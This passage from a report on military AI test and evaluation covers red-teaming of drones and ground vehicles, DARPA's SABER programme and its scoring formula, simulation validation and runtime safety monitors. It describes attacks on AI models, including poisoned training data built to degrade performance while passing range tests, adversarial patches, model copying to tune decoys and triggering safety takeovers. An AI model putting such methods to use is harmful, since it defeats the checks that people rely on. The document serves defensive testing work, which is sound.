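The test team needs a jammer and a crew to cut off the drone's satellite signals over a snowfield. Somebody has to decide how strong the jammer is, where it stands, whether the crew may move it and whether they know that the drone has trouble with snow. A crew that knows this and can move will probably defeat the drone far more often than one that has to switch the jammer on at a set time from one hill. Describing both results only as performance "under jamming" would hide that difference.

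### Scripted or free to adapt

A scripted enemy does the same thing on every flight. For example, a jammer might turn on when the drone is two kilometres from the road and turn off five minutes later. Because this stays the same, testers can compare how the drone performs by day and by night, or with last month's software and this month's. If the jammer crew improved from week to week, the drone could appear to get worse even though it hadn't changed.

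A red team that is free to adapt can watch the drone and find a way to attack it that the test planners had not thought of. For example, after three flights its members may notice that the drone always returns along the same river, and wait for it there. But if the team does this only once, in one place, nobody knows how often it would work, and a different team might never have noticed the route.

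Testers can combine free play with scripted attacks by letting the red team choose its own attacks for a few days, then scripting the most effective one and repeating it. The river ambush might succeed the first time and then only twice in the next ten flights. For repeated adversarial tests, the Department of Defense suggests using AI to play the adversary. An AI opponent in a simulation can try thousands of variations overnight, but only those the simulation allows. The department also warns that repeated attacks wear out the test vehicles, so a programme may need extra ones.

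### How much the red team knows

Security researchers classify attackers by how much access they have to the system. A white-box attacker has full access, including to the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. A gray-box attacker has partial access, perhaps to the list of sensors and a similar model. A black-box attacker can only give the system inputs and observe its outputs. A hidden-box attacker has even less access and may have to rely on what is visible from a distance.

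White-box tests find weaknesses efficiently, but they can exaggerate what an enemy could do soon. Hidden-box tests can understate an enemy's abilities, because a red team may spend most of a one-week test learning what a foreign intelligence service would have spent two years learning. Giving the team some information about the system at the start can therefore be more realistic than giving it none. An enemy may also capture a drone and take it apart once the system is in use.

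Testers therefore learn more by running the same attack at several levels of access. Suppose the red team defeats the drone in eight flights out of ten when it has the weights and in one out of ten when it doesn't. Keeping the software secret then gives the drone a lot of protection, and the owners need a plan in case it leaks. If the team still succeeds seven times out of ten without the weights, secrecy offers little protection and the developers have to fix the drone itself.

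### Four kinds of threat

| Threat | What it acts on | Example against the drone | What the stand-in has to get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic | Radio links, satellite navigation, other sensors | Jamming or false signals | Strength, position and timing |
| Cyber | Software, networks, stored data | An altered map | The way in, and the time and skill it takes |
| Physical | The scene in front of the sensors | Netting, smoke, decoys | Appearance to every sensor, including thermal cameras |
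| Adversarial machine learning | What a model has learned, or how it reads its inputs | A surface pattern that the recognition software misreads | The effect at real distances, angles and light levels |

An adversarial machine-learning attack usually needs one of the other three to deliver it. For example, an attacker has to put a misleading pattern on a physical object, or get poisoned training data into the developers' files. The Department of Defense therefore tells live fire testers to consider a system's data, model and sensors as places to attack.

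Jamming and smoke together can defeat a drone that copes with either alone, and one threat can also strengthen another. For example, an intruder might copy the drone's recognition model, and decoy builders could then test their decoys against the copy. A cyber team testing alone might record the copying as a minor leak.

### Checking the stand-ins against intelligence

A red team's equipment should resemble what a real enemy has or soon will have. *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, guidance from DAU, the Pentagon's school for acquisition staff, tells programmes to base a realistic test environment on an official threat assessment. The test plan must also explain how the system will demonstrate its performance against threats described in a document that the Defense Intelligence Agency or a service's own intelligence organisation has validated.

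The stand-in is rarely an exact copy, so testers have to list the differences and judge which ones matter. Suppose the real jammer is four times as powerful as the one on the test range. In open air, signal strength falls with the square of distance, so the weaker jammer produces the same signal at the drone from half as far away. That may be enough to test whether the navigation software copes, but not how long the drone stays jammed, because the weaker jammer covers a smaller area and the drone flies out of it sooner.

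Intelligence is also incomplete and takes time to collect. A test in 2026 may have to represent an enemy of 2030, and testers cannot check a stand-in for a future weapon against the real one. DOT&E wants ranges to emulate future as well as current enemy capabilities and tactics. It also wants more and better-integrated open-air range space for testing many systems together.

Adversarial machine learning makes it even harder to check how accurately a test represents the enemy. An intelligence service can photograph a jammer or measure its signal, but an enemy's ability to mislead a recognition model consists mostly of people, software and access to data, and may leave nothing to photograph. Testers will often have to assume what a competent group could do with a given budget and level of access. They should write that assumption down, because two sensible teams could choose very different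 budgets.

### The two stages of US cyber testing

Operational cyber testing in the US starts with a cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment and ends with a simulated attack. In the cooperative assessment, testers work with the people who own and maintain the system. They get documents, accounts and time with the equipment, and look for as many weaknesses as they can. For the drone, they might find that the laptop that loads its maps accepts files without checking their origin, along with thirty less serious problems. They would not yet know whether an enemy could reach the laptop, or whether the launch crew would notice a false map.

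In the second stage, an adversarial assessment, a red team acts as an enemy would while a unit uses the system for its mission. Evaluators record whether the red team gets in, whether the defenders notice and what happens to the mission. Suppose the red team reaches the laptop in two days, but the crew spots the false map before launch and reloads the right one. The weakness is real, but for now the crew's check keeps it from causing the mission to fail.

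An adversarial assessment covers few weaknesses, because a red team that has found one good way in has little reason to look for others. If the owners skip the cooperative stage, the red team may spend its week on faults that an administrator with a checklist could have found. Skipping the adversarial stage leaves the owners with thirty-one problems and little evidence about which ones would cause a mission to fail. The owners also need time for repairs between the stages, or the red team will mostly confirm known problems.

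AI had no equivalent in early 2025, according to the Army officer Nathaniel Bastian. He manages the SABER programme at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), his presentation to possible bidders, showed six established stages of cyber testing. Four of these take place during development and include an earlier pair of cooperative and adversarial tests. For AI security, the presentation showed only three early stages, all tentative, the last of which consisted of isolated searches for vulnerabilities.

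Bastian also listed what was missing: adequate tools, a suitable testing ground, tactics developed for field use, and guidelines for certifying AI red teams. Three months earlier, the Department of Defense had ordered live fire testers to include data poisoning, evasion and extraction, but if he was right, nobody was yet equipped to carry out those tests properly.

### The premise of SABER

DARPA's SABER programme starts from the claim, made on its web page *SABER*, that adversarial AI attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", and the agency concludes that the operational risks are largely unknown. An enemy who had carried out such an attack would have good reason to keep it secret, so the claim is safest read as a statement about what US testers had seen. It also concerns attacks designed around a model's own weaknesses, not ordinary camouflage, which is much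 older.

Researchers have demonstrated many such attacks in laboratories. The programme's solicitation, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), explains why these results may not carry over to the field. The researchers often have the model's weights and complete control over its input. In the field, an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that misleads recognition software, has to work despite glare, weather and changing light. The drone's movement also changes the distance and viewing angle, and the camera's processing alters the image.

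Suppose a patch hides a vehicle in 90 per cent of single photographs, and a drone takes 20 photographs as it flies past and reports the vehicle if it recognises it in any one of them. If the photographs were independent, the patch would hide the vehicle in all 20 with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. But the light and the patch are much the same throughout, so the real figure probably lies somewhere between 12 and 90 per cent, and only flights can narrow that range.

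DARPA treats the laboratory results as an upper bound on what the attacks achieve in practice. That is a fair assumption for a single attack on a single model. A combination of attacks could still do more harm than any one of them did in the laboratory, and Bastian says in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that researchers haven't fully explored how an adversary might combine them. He told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that the field has concentrated too much on the model. An enemy could also attack the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the systems that developers use to train and update the model.

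### A ground vehicle and a drone

SABER has two nine-month exercises. Each includes four experiments of about a week, in months 1, 3, 6 and 9. In month 1 the red team uses only existing techniques, which gives a baseline. The later experiments add tools that the programme's contractors have developed.

| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Normal task | Drive itself across country to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
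| Red team's aim | Lower its average speed | Lower its rate of mission success |
| Likely sensors | Optical and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, radar, lidar (laser ranging) | Optical camera, perhaps thermal |
| Light | Ambient light and its own | Ambient light only |
| Movement | Along fairly predictable paths | In three dimensions, from any direction |

The drone exercise is mission-based as this report uses the term. Average speed is a weaker measure than mission success because a supply vehicle that arrives ten minutes late may still have done its job. A vehicle that drives quickly to the wrong place could also score well on speed, unless the evaluators count only progress towards the goal.

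The choice of ground vehicle also matters, because jamming satellite positioning alone might achieve little against one that uses RACER, DARPA's software for driving off-road. One bidder assumed in a question that the test vehicle would use RACER, and the agency did not correct this in its answer. Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026) reports that RACER vehicles have driven across complex terrain without satellite positioning or pre-mapped routes.

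Bastian argues that the two machines cover enough variety for the red team's tactics to apply to new systems, but two is a small sample for that claim. The machines also differ in all five rows of the table, so if a patch fools the drone but not the ground vehicle, nobody can tell whether the cause was the viewing angle, the sensors or the way the machine moves. A designed experiment would separate these factors.

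DARPA gives the red team no passwords, model weights or backdoors beforehand. But DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the experiments will cover all four levels of access, from white-box to hidden-box. These statements are compatible if the red team makes its early attempts with no information and the government then releases it in steps. The red team will also try attacks of varying stealth, and it must degrade the decisions of a human supervisor as well as the machine. Including the supervisor is valuable because a person may notice what the software misses.

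The red team learns from one experiment to the next, but there is no back-and-forth with the machine's owners during the tests. SABER does not aim to make the machines more robust, although the owners will get feedback. If the owners leave the machine unchanged, the red team is improving against a fixed target, but if they repair it between experiments, the later scores apply to a different machine from the earlier ones.

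DARPA gives the example of poisoned training data that makes a model perform worse in one environment but still do well on test ranges. The model would then pass even a faultless operational test on the range. SABER includes a working system for retraining models, so the red team can also attack that stage, though DARPA does not guarantee that the owners will train on the poisoned data.

### Scoring the red team

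DARPA measures progress with a score for the red team, *R*:

*R* = 1 / (θ_P·*P* + θ_T·*T* + θ_C·*C*)

*P* is the machine's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and money the attack takes, scaled between zero and one. The three θs are weights that add up to one and reflect how much each quantity matters in the setting. A strong, quick, cheap attack makes the bottom of the fraction small and the score high.

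Suppose the weights are 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost. An early attack cuts the drone's success rate to 40 per cent of normal, so *P* = 0.4. With *T* = 0.6 and *C* = 0.4, the score is 1 / (0.20 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 1 / 0.45 = 2.22. A later attack has *P* = 0.3, *T* = 0.4 and *C* = 0.4, so it scores 1 / (0.15 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 1 / 0.35 = 2.86, which is 29 per cent higher. DARPA's targets are 10 per cent above the baseline in month 3, 20 per cent in month 6 and 40 per cent in month 9, so this red team would meet the second target and miss the third.

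Half of the improvement came from doing more harm and half from working faster. A team could get the same 2.86 by cutting *T* from 0.6 to 0.2, without doing any more harm to the drone. This is partly intended, because a faster attack is more useful to an enemy and DARPA wants to see the trade-offs. But because the score adds the three terms, an attack that does nothing, instantly and for free (*P* = 1, *T* = *C* = 0), scores 2, the same as one that stops the drone every time but takes the maximum time and money. Bastian's slides show a "feasibility boundary" that might exclude useless attacks, but they give no values for it. Anyone reading a SABER score will therefore need to see *P*, *T* and *C* separately.

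Chance can also move the score. Suppose drones succeed in eight of ten ordinary missions and three of ten attacked ones, so that *P* = 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. With the same weights and the early attack's time and cost, the score is 2.29. If one more attacked mission had failed, *P* would be 0.25 and the score 2.67, which is 17 per cent higher and past the team's month 3 target. A team may not fly many more than ten attacked missions in a week of testing.

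Comparisons between the exercises are even weaker, because DARPA will scale time and cost separately in each one, using that exercise's baseline results, and may change the weights. The ground vehicle will also face increasingly difficult terrain. Dividing by normal performance in the same terrain partly corrects for this, but an attack may work better where driving is already hard.

A single government team, possibly drawn from national laboratories and research centres, plans the exercises, carries out the attacks with the contractors' tools and assesses the results. DARPA acknowledges that the score measures this team most directly. A 40 per cent rise would be easier to believe if an outside group checked the raw mission records.

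### The mission failure rate problem

The version of the score in Bastian's slides seems to contain a mistake. The slides define *P* as *N* divided by *B*, where *B* is normal performance and *N* is performance under attack. This works for the ground vehicle, where both are average speeds. For the drone, however, a table gives *B* as the mission success rate but *N* as the mission failure rate.

Suppose the drone normally succeeds in 80 per cent of missions and an attack cuts this to 20 per cent. The failure rate under attack is then 80 per cent, so the table gives *P* = 0.8 / 0.8 = 1. A stronger attack that cuts success to 10 per cent gives 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.13, so *P* would rise and the red team's score would fall as the attacks improved. Using success rates in both places correctly gives a lower *P* for the stronger attack, 0.125 compared with 0.25.

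The formal solicitation, which DARPA issued on the same day as the slides, settles the matter. It defines *P* as the same performance measure with and without the attack and says that the ratio lies between zero and one. It also gives the aim of the drone exercise as reducing the success rate. The table in the slides therefore seems to describe what the red team wants, and not the number that goes into the formula. The later answers to bidders do not revise the definition. (The slides also call 1/*R* a stand-in for operational risk, although 1/*R* gets smaller as attacks get better.)

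### Contracts in 2026, but no public results

DARPA told bidders to plan for a start in early November 2025, but the contracts came later. BAE Systems received $3.9 million on 1 February 2026, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), a repost of the official notice. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks on AI and take part in field tests.

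The plan allows four months for preparation, nine for each exercise and two to finish. If February 2026 was the first month, the ground vehicle experiments would fall at about the end of June, August and November 2026 and February 2027, and the drone experiments would run from March to November 2027. There was no public sign of results by early December 2026. The exercises require security clearances and DARPA reviews publications in advance, so the lack of published results is weak evidence about whether the attacks worked. For now, SABER is evidence of how the Pentagon plans to test these attacks, but the question it was set up to answer has no public answer yet.

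### What an incomplete enemy is worth

SABER deliberately limits its enemy to attacks that affect the AI, which excludes tampering directly with a vehicle's steering and cyberattacks on command posts. Bidders could assume that the machines operate alone and not in swarms, and the programme leaves out generative AI. These limits make sense for research into one kind of weakness. But a real enemy would take whichever route was easiest, so even if the red team did very poorly, that would not show that the vehicle was safe.

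Critics of such tests can argue that testing against an incomplete enemy is worse than leaving a gap in the data, because people act on the result. Suppose a drone has ten exploitable weaknesses, and the red team's equipment can reveal six of them. The team finds five, and the developers fix them. This improves the drone, but if commanders then send it alone on missions they used to give to crewed aircraft, they may lose more missions than before through the five weaknesses that remain. Developers can also tune a system to the specific jammer used in every test, which does not protect it against a different one.

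The five weaknesses were real, and an enemy can no longer use them. A red team can show that an attack works without imitating every enemy, provided that some enemy could plausibly carry it out. Testers who waited until they could represent the enemy completely would never test, because nobody can represent weapons and tactics that don't exist yet.

Older cyber tests support both positions. MeriTalk reported that operational tests in fiscal year 2018 found vulnerabilities that DOT&E considered critical to missions, even though the attackers were only US red teams. The red teams also had more difficulty getting in than before. ExecutiveGov's *DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture* says that DOT&E called this improvement encouraging but estimated that it was not outpacing the growing abilities of potential adversaries. The red teams' difficulty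 did not prove that the systems were safe, because it measured the defences only against those teams, and the real enemy may have improved faster.

The objection is therefore stronger when someone wants to declare the system safe than when the purpose is to find faults. Much of the danger comes from how people report the result. A commander who reads "The drone withstood electronic attack" may assume too much. A report that the drone completed nine of ten missions against one fixed jammer, and that nobody tried false satellite signals or poisoned training data, is less likely to mislead. The next test team can also use it to see which attacks still need testing.

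## Running the test on ranges and in simulation

On a test day the team may have one drone, a launch crew, a parked truck and a jammer. The mission it wants to study also includes an artillery unit waiting for the drone's report, a friendly helicopter in the same airspace and a dozen moving enemy vehicles. Few ranges could supply all of that at once, so testers fly part of the mission and simulate the rest.

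### Mixing real and simulated forces

This is usually called live, virtual and constructive testing. Live elements are real people using real equipment in real places. Virtual elements are people operating simulated equipment, such as a pilot in a flight simulator. Constructive elements exist only in software, which also controls what they do.

In the drone's mission, a real crew might launch the real drone while a pilot in a simulator flies the helicopter and a computer drives eleven of the twelve vehicles. A network shares all their positions, and test software on board adds the simulated vehicles to the drone's picture of its surroundings.

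| Element | Good for learning | Poor for learning |
|---|---|---|
| Live | How sensors, radios, batteries and crews cope with real conditions | What happens in rare, dangerous or forbidden conditions |
| Virtual | How people make decisions and share work with the machine | How cold, fear or a faulty cable affects them |
| Constructive | How results change over thousands of variations or with large forces | Anything the programmers left out or got wrong |

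*Test and Evaluation of Autonomy for Air Platforms* (Livermore and Leonard, 2020), a handbook for US Air Force testers, describes a collision-avoidance test in which a real aircraft flies towards a simulated one. The software on board reacts as it would to a real aircraft, and nobody risks a collision. But the sensors don't have to detect the simulated aircraft, so the team must test them separately.

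Because of that gap, a test can miss exploitable weaknesses. A decoy works by fooling the camera and the recognition software, and sending the drone a message that there is a truck 400 metres ahead bypasses both. Testers can bring the recognition software back into the test by feeding the drone simulated images, but the result then depends on how closely those images resemble what the camera would have recorded.

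In a 2026 US Air Force test, a YFQ-44A, an uncrewed combat aircraft made by Anduril, fired an air-to-air missile at a simulated target over the Mojave Desert. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, earlier flights had checked how the aircraft handled with an inert missile attached and whether the data link between aircraft and missile worked. Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) reported that the missile fired in the test was also inert. Such a test can show whether the aircraft carries out an order to fire, but it reveals much less about how likely the missile is to hit a real aircraft that is jamming and turning away.

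Testers can also keep both sides' aircraft real and simulate only the weapons. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* for fiscal 2024 describes a system for this called Open-Air Battle Shaping. When someone "fires", a computer models the weapon's performance and removes any aircraft the simulated weapon hits, while the rest keep fighting.

The Department of Defense advises starting with mostly constructive elements and adding virtual and live ones as the system matures. After simulation and before testing the finished aircraft, a team can run the autonomy software on a surrogate aircraft, which may be as simple as a foam model, so that a crash costs little. But the model vibrates differently from the finished drone and carries a different camera, so a good result is evidence about the software and only weak evidence about the drone that soldiers will use.

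### Checking a simulation against real flights

Livermore and Leonard expect most test points to be run in simulation, with real flights reserved for the most important ones. This makes sense only if the simulation is accurate enough. To check, the team uses the simulation to predict the results of upcoming flights, records the predictions, and compares them with what happens when it flies. The flights must be new because a simulation that developers have adjusted to match earlier flights will agree with those flights even if it can't predict others.

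Suppose the team makes predictions for three conditions and flies 20 missions in each (the numbers are invented):

| Condition | Predicted success rate | Successes in 20 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Farmland, clear signals | 95% | 19 |
| Woodland, clear signals | 80% | 15 |
| Snowfield, satellite signals jammed | 75% | 6 |

The farmland result matches the prediction exactly. In woodland the drone did slightly worse than predicted, but a drone with a true success rate of 80 per cent would have 15 or fewer successes in more than a third of such trials. Over the jammed snowfield, a drone with a true success rate of 75 per cent would do this badly only about three times in 100,000. The simulation is wrong for that condition, and the team should stop using it there until the developers have found out why and it has passed a new comparison.

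The woodland result is weaker support than it looks, because 15 successes in 20 are compatible with any true rate from about 51 to 91 per cent. A simulation can also predict the overall success rate correctly because its errors cancel out. Suppose it predicts that the drone will find the vehicle 95 per cent of the time and that 84 per cent of its reports will get through, which gives 80 per cent overall. If the real figures are the other way round, the overall prediction is still correct, but the simulated drone finds vehicles more often than the real one, which would mislead anyone using the simulation to study camouflage. Testers should therefore also compare intermediate results from the simulation and real flights, such as the distance at which the drone first recognises a vehicle. One flight may provide dozens of these measurements but only one success or failure.

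The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.102* (2024) governs the verification, validation and accreditation of simulations used in operational and live fire tests. Verification checks that the software correctly implements the model, validation checks the model against the world, and accreditation is a formal decision to accept the simulation for a particular purpose. Earlier guidance from DOT&E requires each test agency to make its own assessment, judge the simulation against criteria it has set, and tailor the validation to the intended use. For the drone, the agency might accredit the simulation only for daytime searches over farmland and woodland with clear signals.

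This limit is frustrating because testers most want a simulation for conditions they cannot stage. They can still check parts of the simulation, for example by measuring a jammer's signal at low power and calculating the effect at full power. The combined result is still a prediction, and the test report should label it as one.

Outsiders may see only part of this process, as a series of flights in 2026 shows. The X-62 VISTA is a modified F-16 fighter that the US Air Force uses to test autonomy software. According to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), an AI agent flew it through 27 intercepts of a real T-38 jet in eight flights, using data from an onboard infrared sensor. This was an advance on earlier tests, which had given the AI simulated target data. But the company did not publish the number of attempts or any predictions to compare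 with the results. Even if there were only 27 attempts, all successful and independent, the failure rate could still be as high as 10.5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

### What to record

If the drone reports a truck 300 metres from its true position, the team can find out why only if they set up the right data recording before take-off.

| Record | For the drone | Question it helps to answer |
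|---|---|---|
| Sensor inputs | Camera images, satellite signals | Could the drone have seen the truck? |
| Picture of the world | Where the software placed the drone and the truck, and how certain it was | Did it misread its inputs? |
| Chosen action | The route it took and the alternatives it rejected | Did it make a poor choice from a correct picture? |
| Operator actions | Commands, with times, and what was on the screen | Did a person cause the error or miss a chance to correct it? |
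| Software version | Code, trained model, map and settings | Did two flights test the same drone? |
| True situation | Positions and radio signals measured by the range | Were the drone's own records right? |

The Department of Defense calls recording a machine's perception and reasoning "cognitive instrumentation". It is meant to help testers distinguish between causes of failure that look the same from outside, such as a coding error, too little training data and a broken sensor. The department warns that the volume of data may be overwhelming, and that even full records may not explain a learned model's decisions. Building the recorder into the drone is also expensive, and much harder if nobody asked for it during design.

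Testers also need to synchronise the drone's clock with the range's. If the drone flies at 20 metres a second and its clock is two seconds behind, its recorded position will appear to be wrong by 40 metres, twice the error the mission allows.

The team may also create faults from a test console, by altering a sensor reading or injecting a software error. It should log these faults as carefully as it logs the drone's behaviour. Otherwise, an analyst may spend a week six months later investigating a fault that the team created.

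In fiscal 2024, DOT&E found that US ranges often fell short on the last row of the table. The quality of position data varied from range to range, and sometimes between aircraft in the same test. Ranges also lacked instruments to capture the many radio signals present, so testers often could not tell why a system that depends on those signals had performed badly. A test in those conditions might show that jamming defeated the drone, but not which signal did it.

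### When a safety monitor ends the mission

Runtime assurance is a monitor that switches control from the autonomous software to a trusted recovery program when the system is about to cross a safety limit. Livermore and Leonard describe it as a "deterministic wrapper", meaning simple, predictable software around a complicated program that nobody can fully check. For the drone, the rule might be to climb and circle whenever it comes within 30 metres of the treetops.

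The monitor lets a team fly new software sooner and take it closer to its limits, where failures are more likely. It can also check commands from the ground and counter corrupted code. The main technical difficulty is deciding where the limit lies, because safety depends on speed, height, wind and many other factors at once. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (EIN Presswire, 2026) reported that the US Air Force Test Pilot School tested improved rules of this kind on the X-62 in April 2026.

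But a takeover also hides what would have happened next. If the drone descends to 30 metres above the trees and the monitor makes it climb, testers can't tell whether the autonomous software would have pulled up at 25 metres or flown the drone into the trees.

If the drone will have the same monitor with the same settings in service, the takeover is part of the system's normal behaviour, and testers should judge the mission by its result. A drone that climbs, circles and still reports in time has succeeded. The team should still count the takeover and find out what set it off, because if an enemy could cause takeovers at will, the safety monitor would itself be an exploitable weakness.

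If the monitor is there only for the test, the team should record any mission it interrupts as interrupted, with an unknown outcome. Suppose that in 40 missions the drone succeeds 30 times and fails four times, and the monitor interrupts the other six. Counting all six as failures gives a success rate of 75 per cent, and counting them all as successes gives 90 per cent. The test report should give both figures. Leaving out the six gives 30 out of 34, or 88 per cent, but assumes that they would have gone as well as the rest, which is unlikely when the monitor steps in only at signs of trouble. The team can narrow the range by replaying the six missions in simulation without the monitor, if the simulation has proved accurate in those conditions.

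### Range rules and the case for loosening them

Range rules can prevent testers from recreating some threats. According to DOT&E, US testers could not jam and falsify satellite navigation signals as often as they needed, or on several ranges at once, partly because of Federal Aviation Administration regulations. Airliners also use these signals. At sea, safety rules bar testers from flying target missiles close to crewed ships or straight at them, so the Navy has tested close-range defences on an old, remotely controlled destroyer.

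When the rules forbid full-strength jamming, the team can use a weaker jamming signal or simulate the loss of satellite signals in software. The simulation tests how the drone navigates without satellites, but not how well its receiver resists jamming. The results should give the jamming signal's strength at the drone, or state that the loss was simulated, and list full-strength jamming as untested.

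Some of these rules date from a time when every aircraft had a crew. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) proposes broadening test safety policies to suit AI-enabled and autonomous systems, which would make testing more efficient. It argues that the failure of an uncrewed system poses a different risk to human life from the failure of a crewed one. Cautious rules also reduce how much a team learns from a test. In the example with six interrupted missions, suppose the drones cost $20,000 each and the team moves the safety limit much closer to the trees. If three of the six then crash and three succeed, the team has lost $60,000 and learned that the success rate was 33 out of 40, or about 83 per cent, rather than only that it was between 75 and 90 per cent.

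One argument against loosening the rules comes from CNAS itself, which cautions that large autonomous systems can still cause financial and operational harm when they fail. Losing one of only two prototypes could stop a programme for a year. Even with no pilot aboard, a failure can endanger people on the ground and in other aircraft, and Livermore and Leonard point to the danger of flying an uncrewed aircraft close to a crewed one. The Department of Defense adds that autonomy moves responsibility for safety from the user to the designers, developers and testers. When there is no test pilot to take over if something looks odd, the rules are one of the few remaining checks on software whose behaviour the team is still trying to learn.

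These objections are much stronger for a jet flying beside a crewed fighter than for a small drone over an empty valley. The CNAS proposal is convincing for the small drone, because the main loss would be the drone itself. For the jet, it is better to keep the strict rules and use a simulated partner until the software has a long record.

### Operators as part of the system

Many designs rely on a person to correct the machine's mistakes. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) argues that testers generally do not check effectively whether people do this, and that they often ignore cases in which a person overrules a machine that was right. It says testers should treat the people whose actions affect performance as part of the system.

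They give the hypothetical example of software that is 95 per cent reliable but whose errors people struggle to correct. It could do worse in use than software that is 90 per cent reliable and works better with its operators. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose operators catch one in five of the first program's errors and four in five of the second's. The combined reliability is then 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2, or 96 per cent, for the first and 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.8, or 98 per cent, for the second. If operators also overrule 3 per cent of the first program's correct decisions, its combined reliability falls to about 93 per cent, which is worse than the software alone.

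Measuring these effects requires human participants, and Helmer and colleagues estimate that for most systems a test might at best get tens of them. AI testing typically relies on huge numbers of trials, but a person can do only a few. Operational tests also need participants who resemble the eventual users, and units cannot spare trained soldiers for long. An operator who has fallen for one decoy will be suspicious of the next, so the team can't repeat the surprise with the same person.

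More missions per person help less than one might expect, because one operator's results tend to resemble one another. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of results by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of missions per person and *ρ* is the correlation between one person's results. If 20 operators fly five missions each and *ρ* = 0.3, the 100 results carry about as much information as 45 independent ones. If a confusing screen misleads one operator in ten, there is a 12 per cent chance that the 20 include nobody it would mislead.

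Simulated operators would make up for the limited number of human participants, but Helmer and colleagues say there is no validated way yet to model people for this purpose. A sensible team therefore uses simulation to find the moments when a human decision matters most, and saves its participants for those.

The choice of participants matters as much as their number. The War Zone's *YFQ-44 Fury Fighter Drone Wraps Contested Operations Test* quotes the unit's commander as saying that a "warfighter, not an engineer or test pilot" controlled the YFQ-44A prototypes on every flight of a 2026 exercise. In another exercise that July, operational testers collected data while airmen serviced, refuelled, loaded and relaunched the aircraft, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026).

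### Orange Flag

The US Air Force's 412th Test Wing runs Orange Flag three times a year from Edwards Air Force Base in California. At the event, developers try new technology alongside many other aircraft and systems, in crowded airspace and on crowded radio frequencies. One event had 41 airborne participants, according to the Air Force Test Center. Much of the work concerns the "kill web", the network that connects sensors, communications and weapons. According to DVIDS's *F-35's taxi for Orange Flag test event* (2026), one aim of the event is to identify that network's strengths and weaknesses.

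The programme first included autonomy in June 2021, when an uncrewed MQ-20 jet flew with government software called Skyborg. Saunders's *Test Flag Enterprise integrates autonomy into Orange Flag* reports that an Orange Flag official called it the first known test of an autonomously operated uncrewed vehicle in a large force test event. The organisers also linked Orange Flag to its sister event in Florida, Emerald Flag. Each had a four-hour test period, and the two were connected for about an hour, the event's director told The War Zone in *War Games In California And Florida Linked To Test Massive “Kill Web”*. That October, Skyborg flew on two MQ-20s at once.

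In February 2025, an MQ-20 at Orange Flag began a flight under government autonomy software and then switched to Shield AI's Hivemind program, according to The Aviationist's *MQ-20 Avenger Flies Autonomously with Hivemind AI at Orange Flag* (2025). This kind of handover is worth testing because the mission may fail during it even if each program works alone. But Shield AI (2025) later described the February flight as focused on "basic administrative tasks". In June, the company followed it with a separate demonstration in which a real MQ-20 worked with its digital twin, a simulated copy.

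Orange Flag is therefore a better example of testing in a realistic setting than of testing against an enemy. The War Zone's *Air Force Combines Wargames To Make The Mother Of All Airpower Testing* explains that it concentrates on developmental work, while a related event, Black Flag, tries out technology and tactics under operational evaluation. The public accounts of these autonomy flights describe what flew and which functions worked, but no exploitable weaknesses, which the military would have good reason to keep secret. Orange Flag also takes place three times a year, so developers who fix a fault may wait about four months to test the fix in the same setting.

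### Shortages of ranges and targets

Even large test events are limited by the equipment available. In its fiscal 2024 report, DOT&E found that no US range had enough jammers, or enough types of jammer, to reproduce a major power's attacks on radar, satellite navigation and data links. It also found too few full-sized targets resembling enemy aircraft and too few aircraft that could stand in for advanced enemy fighters. Simulation could not fill all of these gaps. Recent programmes in shipboard electronic warfare had only two threat models validated by the intelligence agencies, and adversaries were developing weapons faster than modellers could represent them.

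In *Test and Evaluation Resources* for fiscal 2025, part of an annual report published in March 2026, DOT&E again asked for more jammers, better position data, mobile equipment to record radio signals and more realistic targets. Specifically for uncrewed systems, it also asked for permanent, regularly updated surrogates and test areas where several machines can operate together safely, with radio frequencies set aside and instruments to measure their effect on the mission. It left out the earlier complaint about rules on satellite jamming but did not report that anyone had relaxed them.

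There was some progress. The Navy was fitting better jammers to its target missiles, and Congress had provided $530 million towards replacing two ageing ships that track missile tests. The replacements will not be fully ready until fiscal 2030 and 2031. DOT&E also planned to study which skills the Pentagon's test workforce lacked after recent staff cuts. New jammers will be of limited use if ranges don't have people to operate them and analyse the recordings.

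## Judging whether a failure is an exploitable weakness

Suppose the drone flies ten missions with its satellite signals jammed and ten without. It fails in four of the jammed missions and in none of the others. The team doesn't yet know what went wrong on board, whether jamming caused it, or whether an enemy could make it happen again. To judge whether an enemy could use the weakness, the team must first reconstruct a failed run, locate the fault, reproduce it and isolate the trigger.

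### Reconstructing the run

In one of the four failures, the drone reported the parked vehicle 300 metres from its true position. The crew wrote: "About 18:50. Drone picked the wrong vehicle." The recordings tell a different story:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:42:10 | The jammer starts, and the drone switches to its camera and stored map |
| 18:43:05 | The drone's estimate of its own position jumps by 300 metres |
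| 18:44:30 | The recognition software marks the right vehicle |
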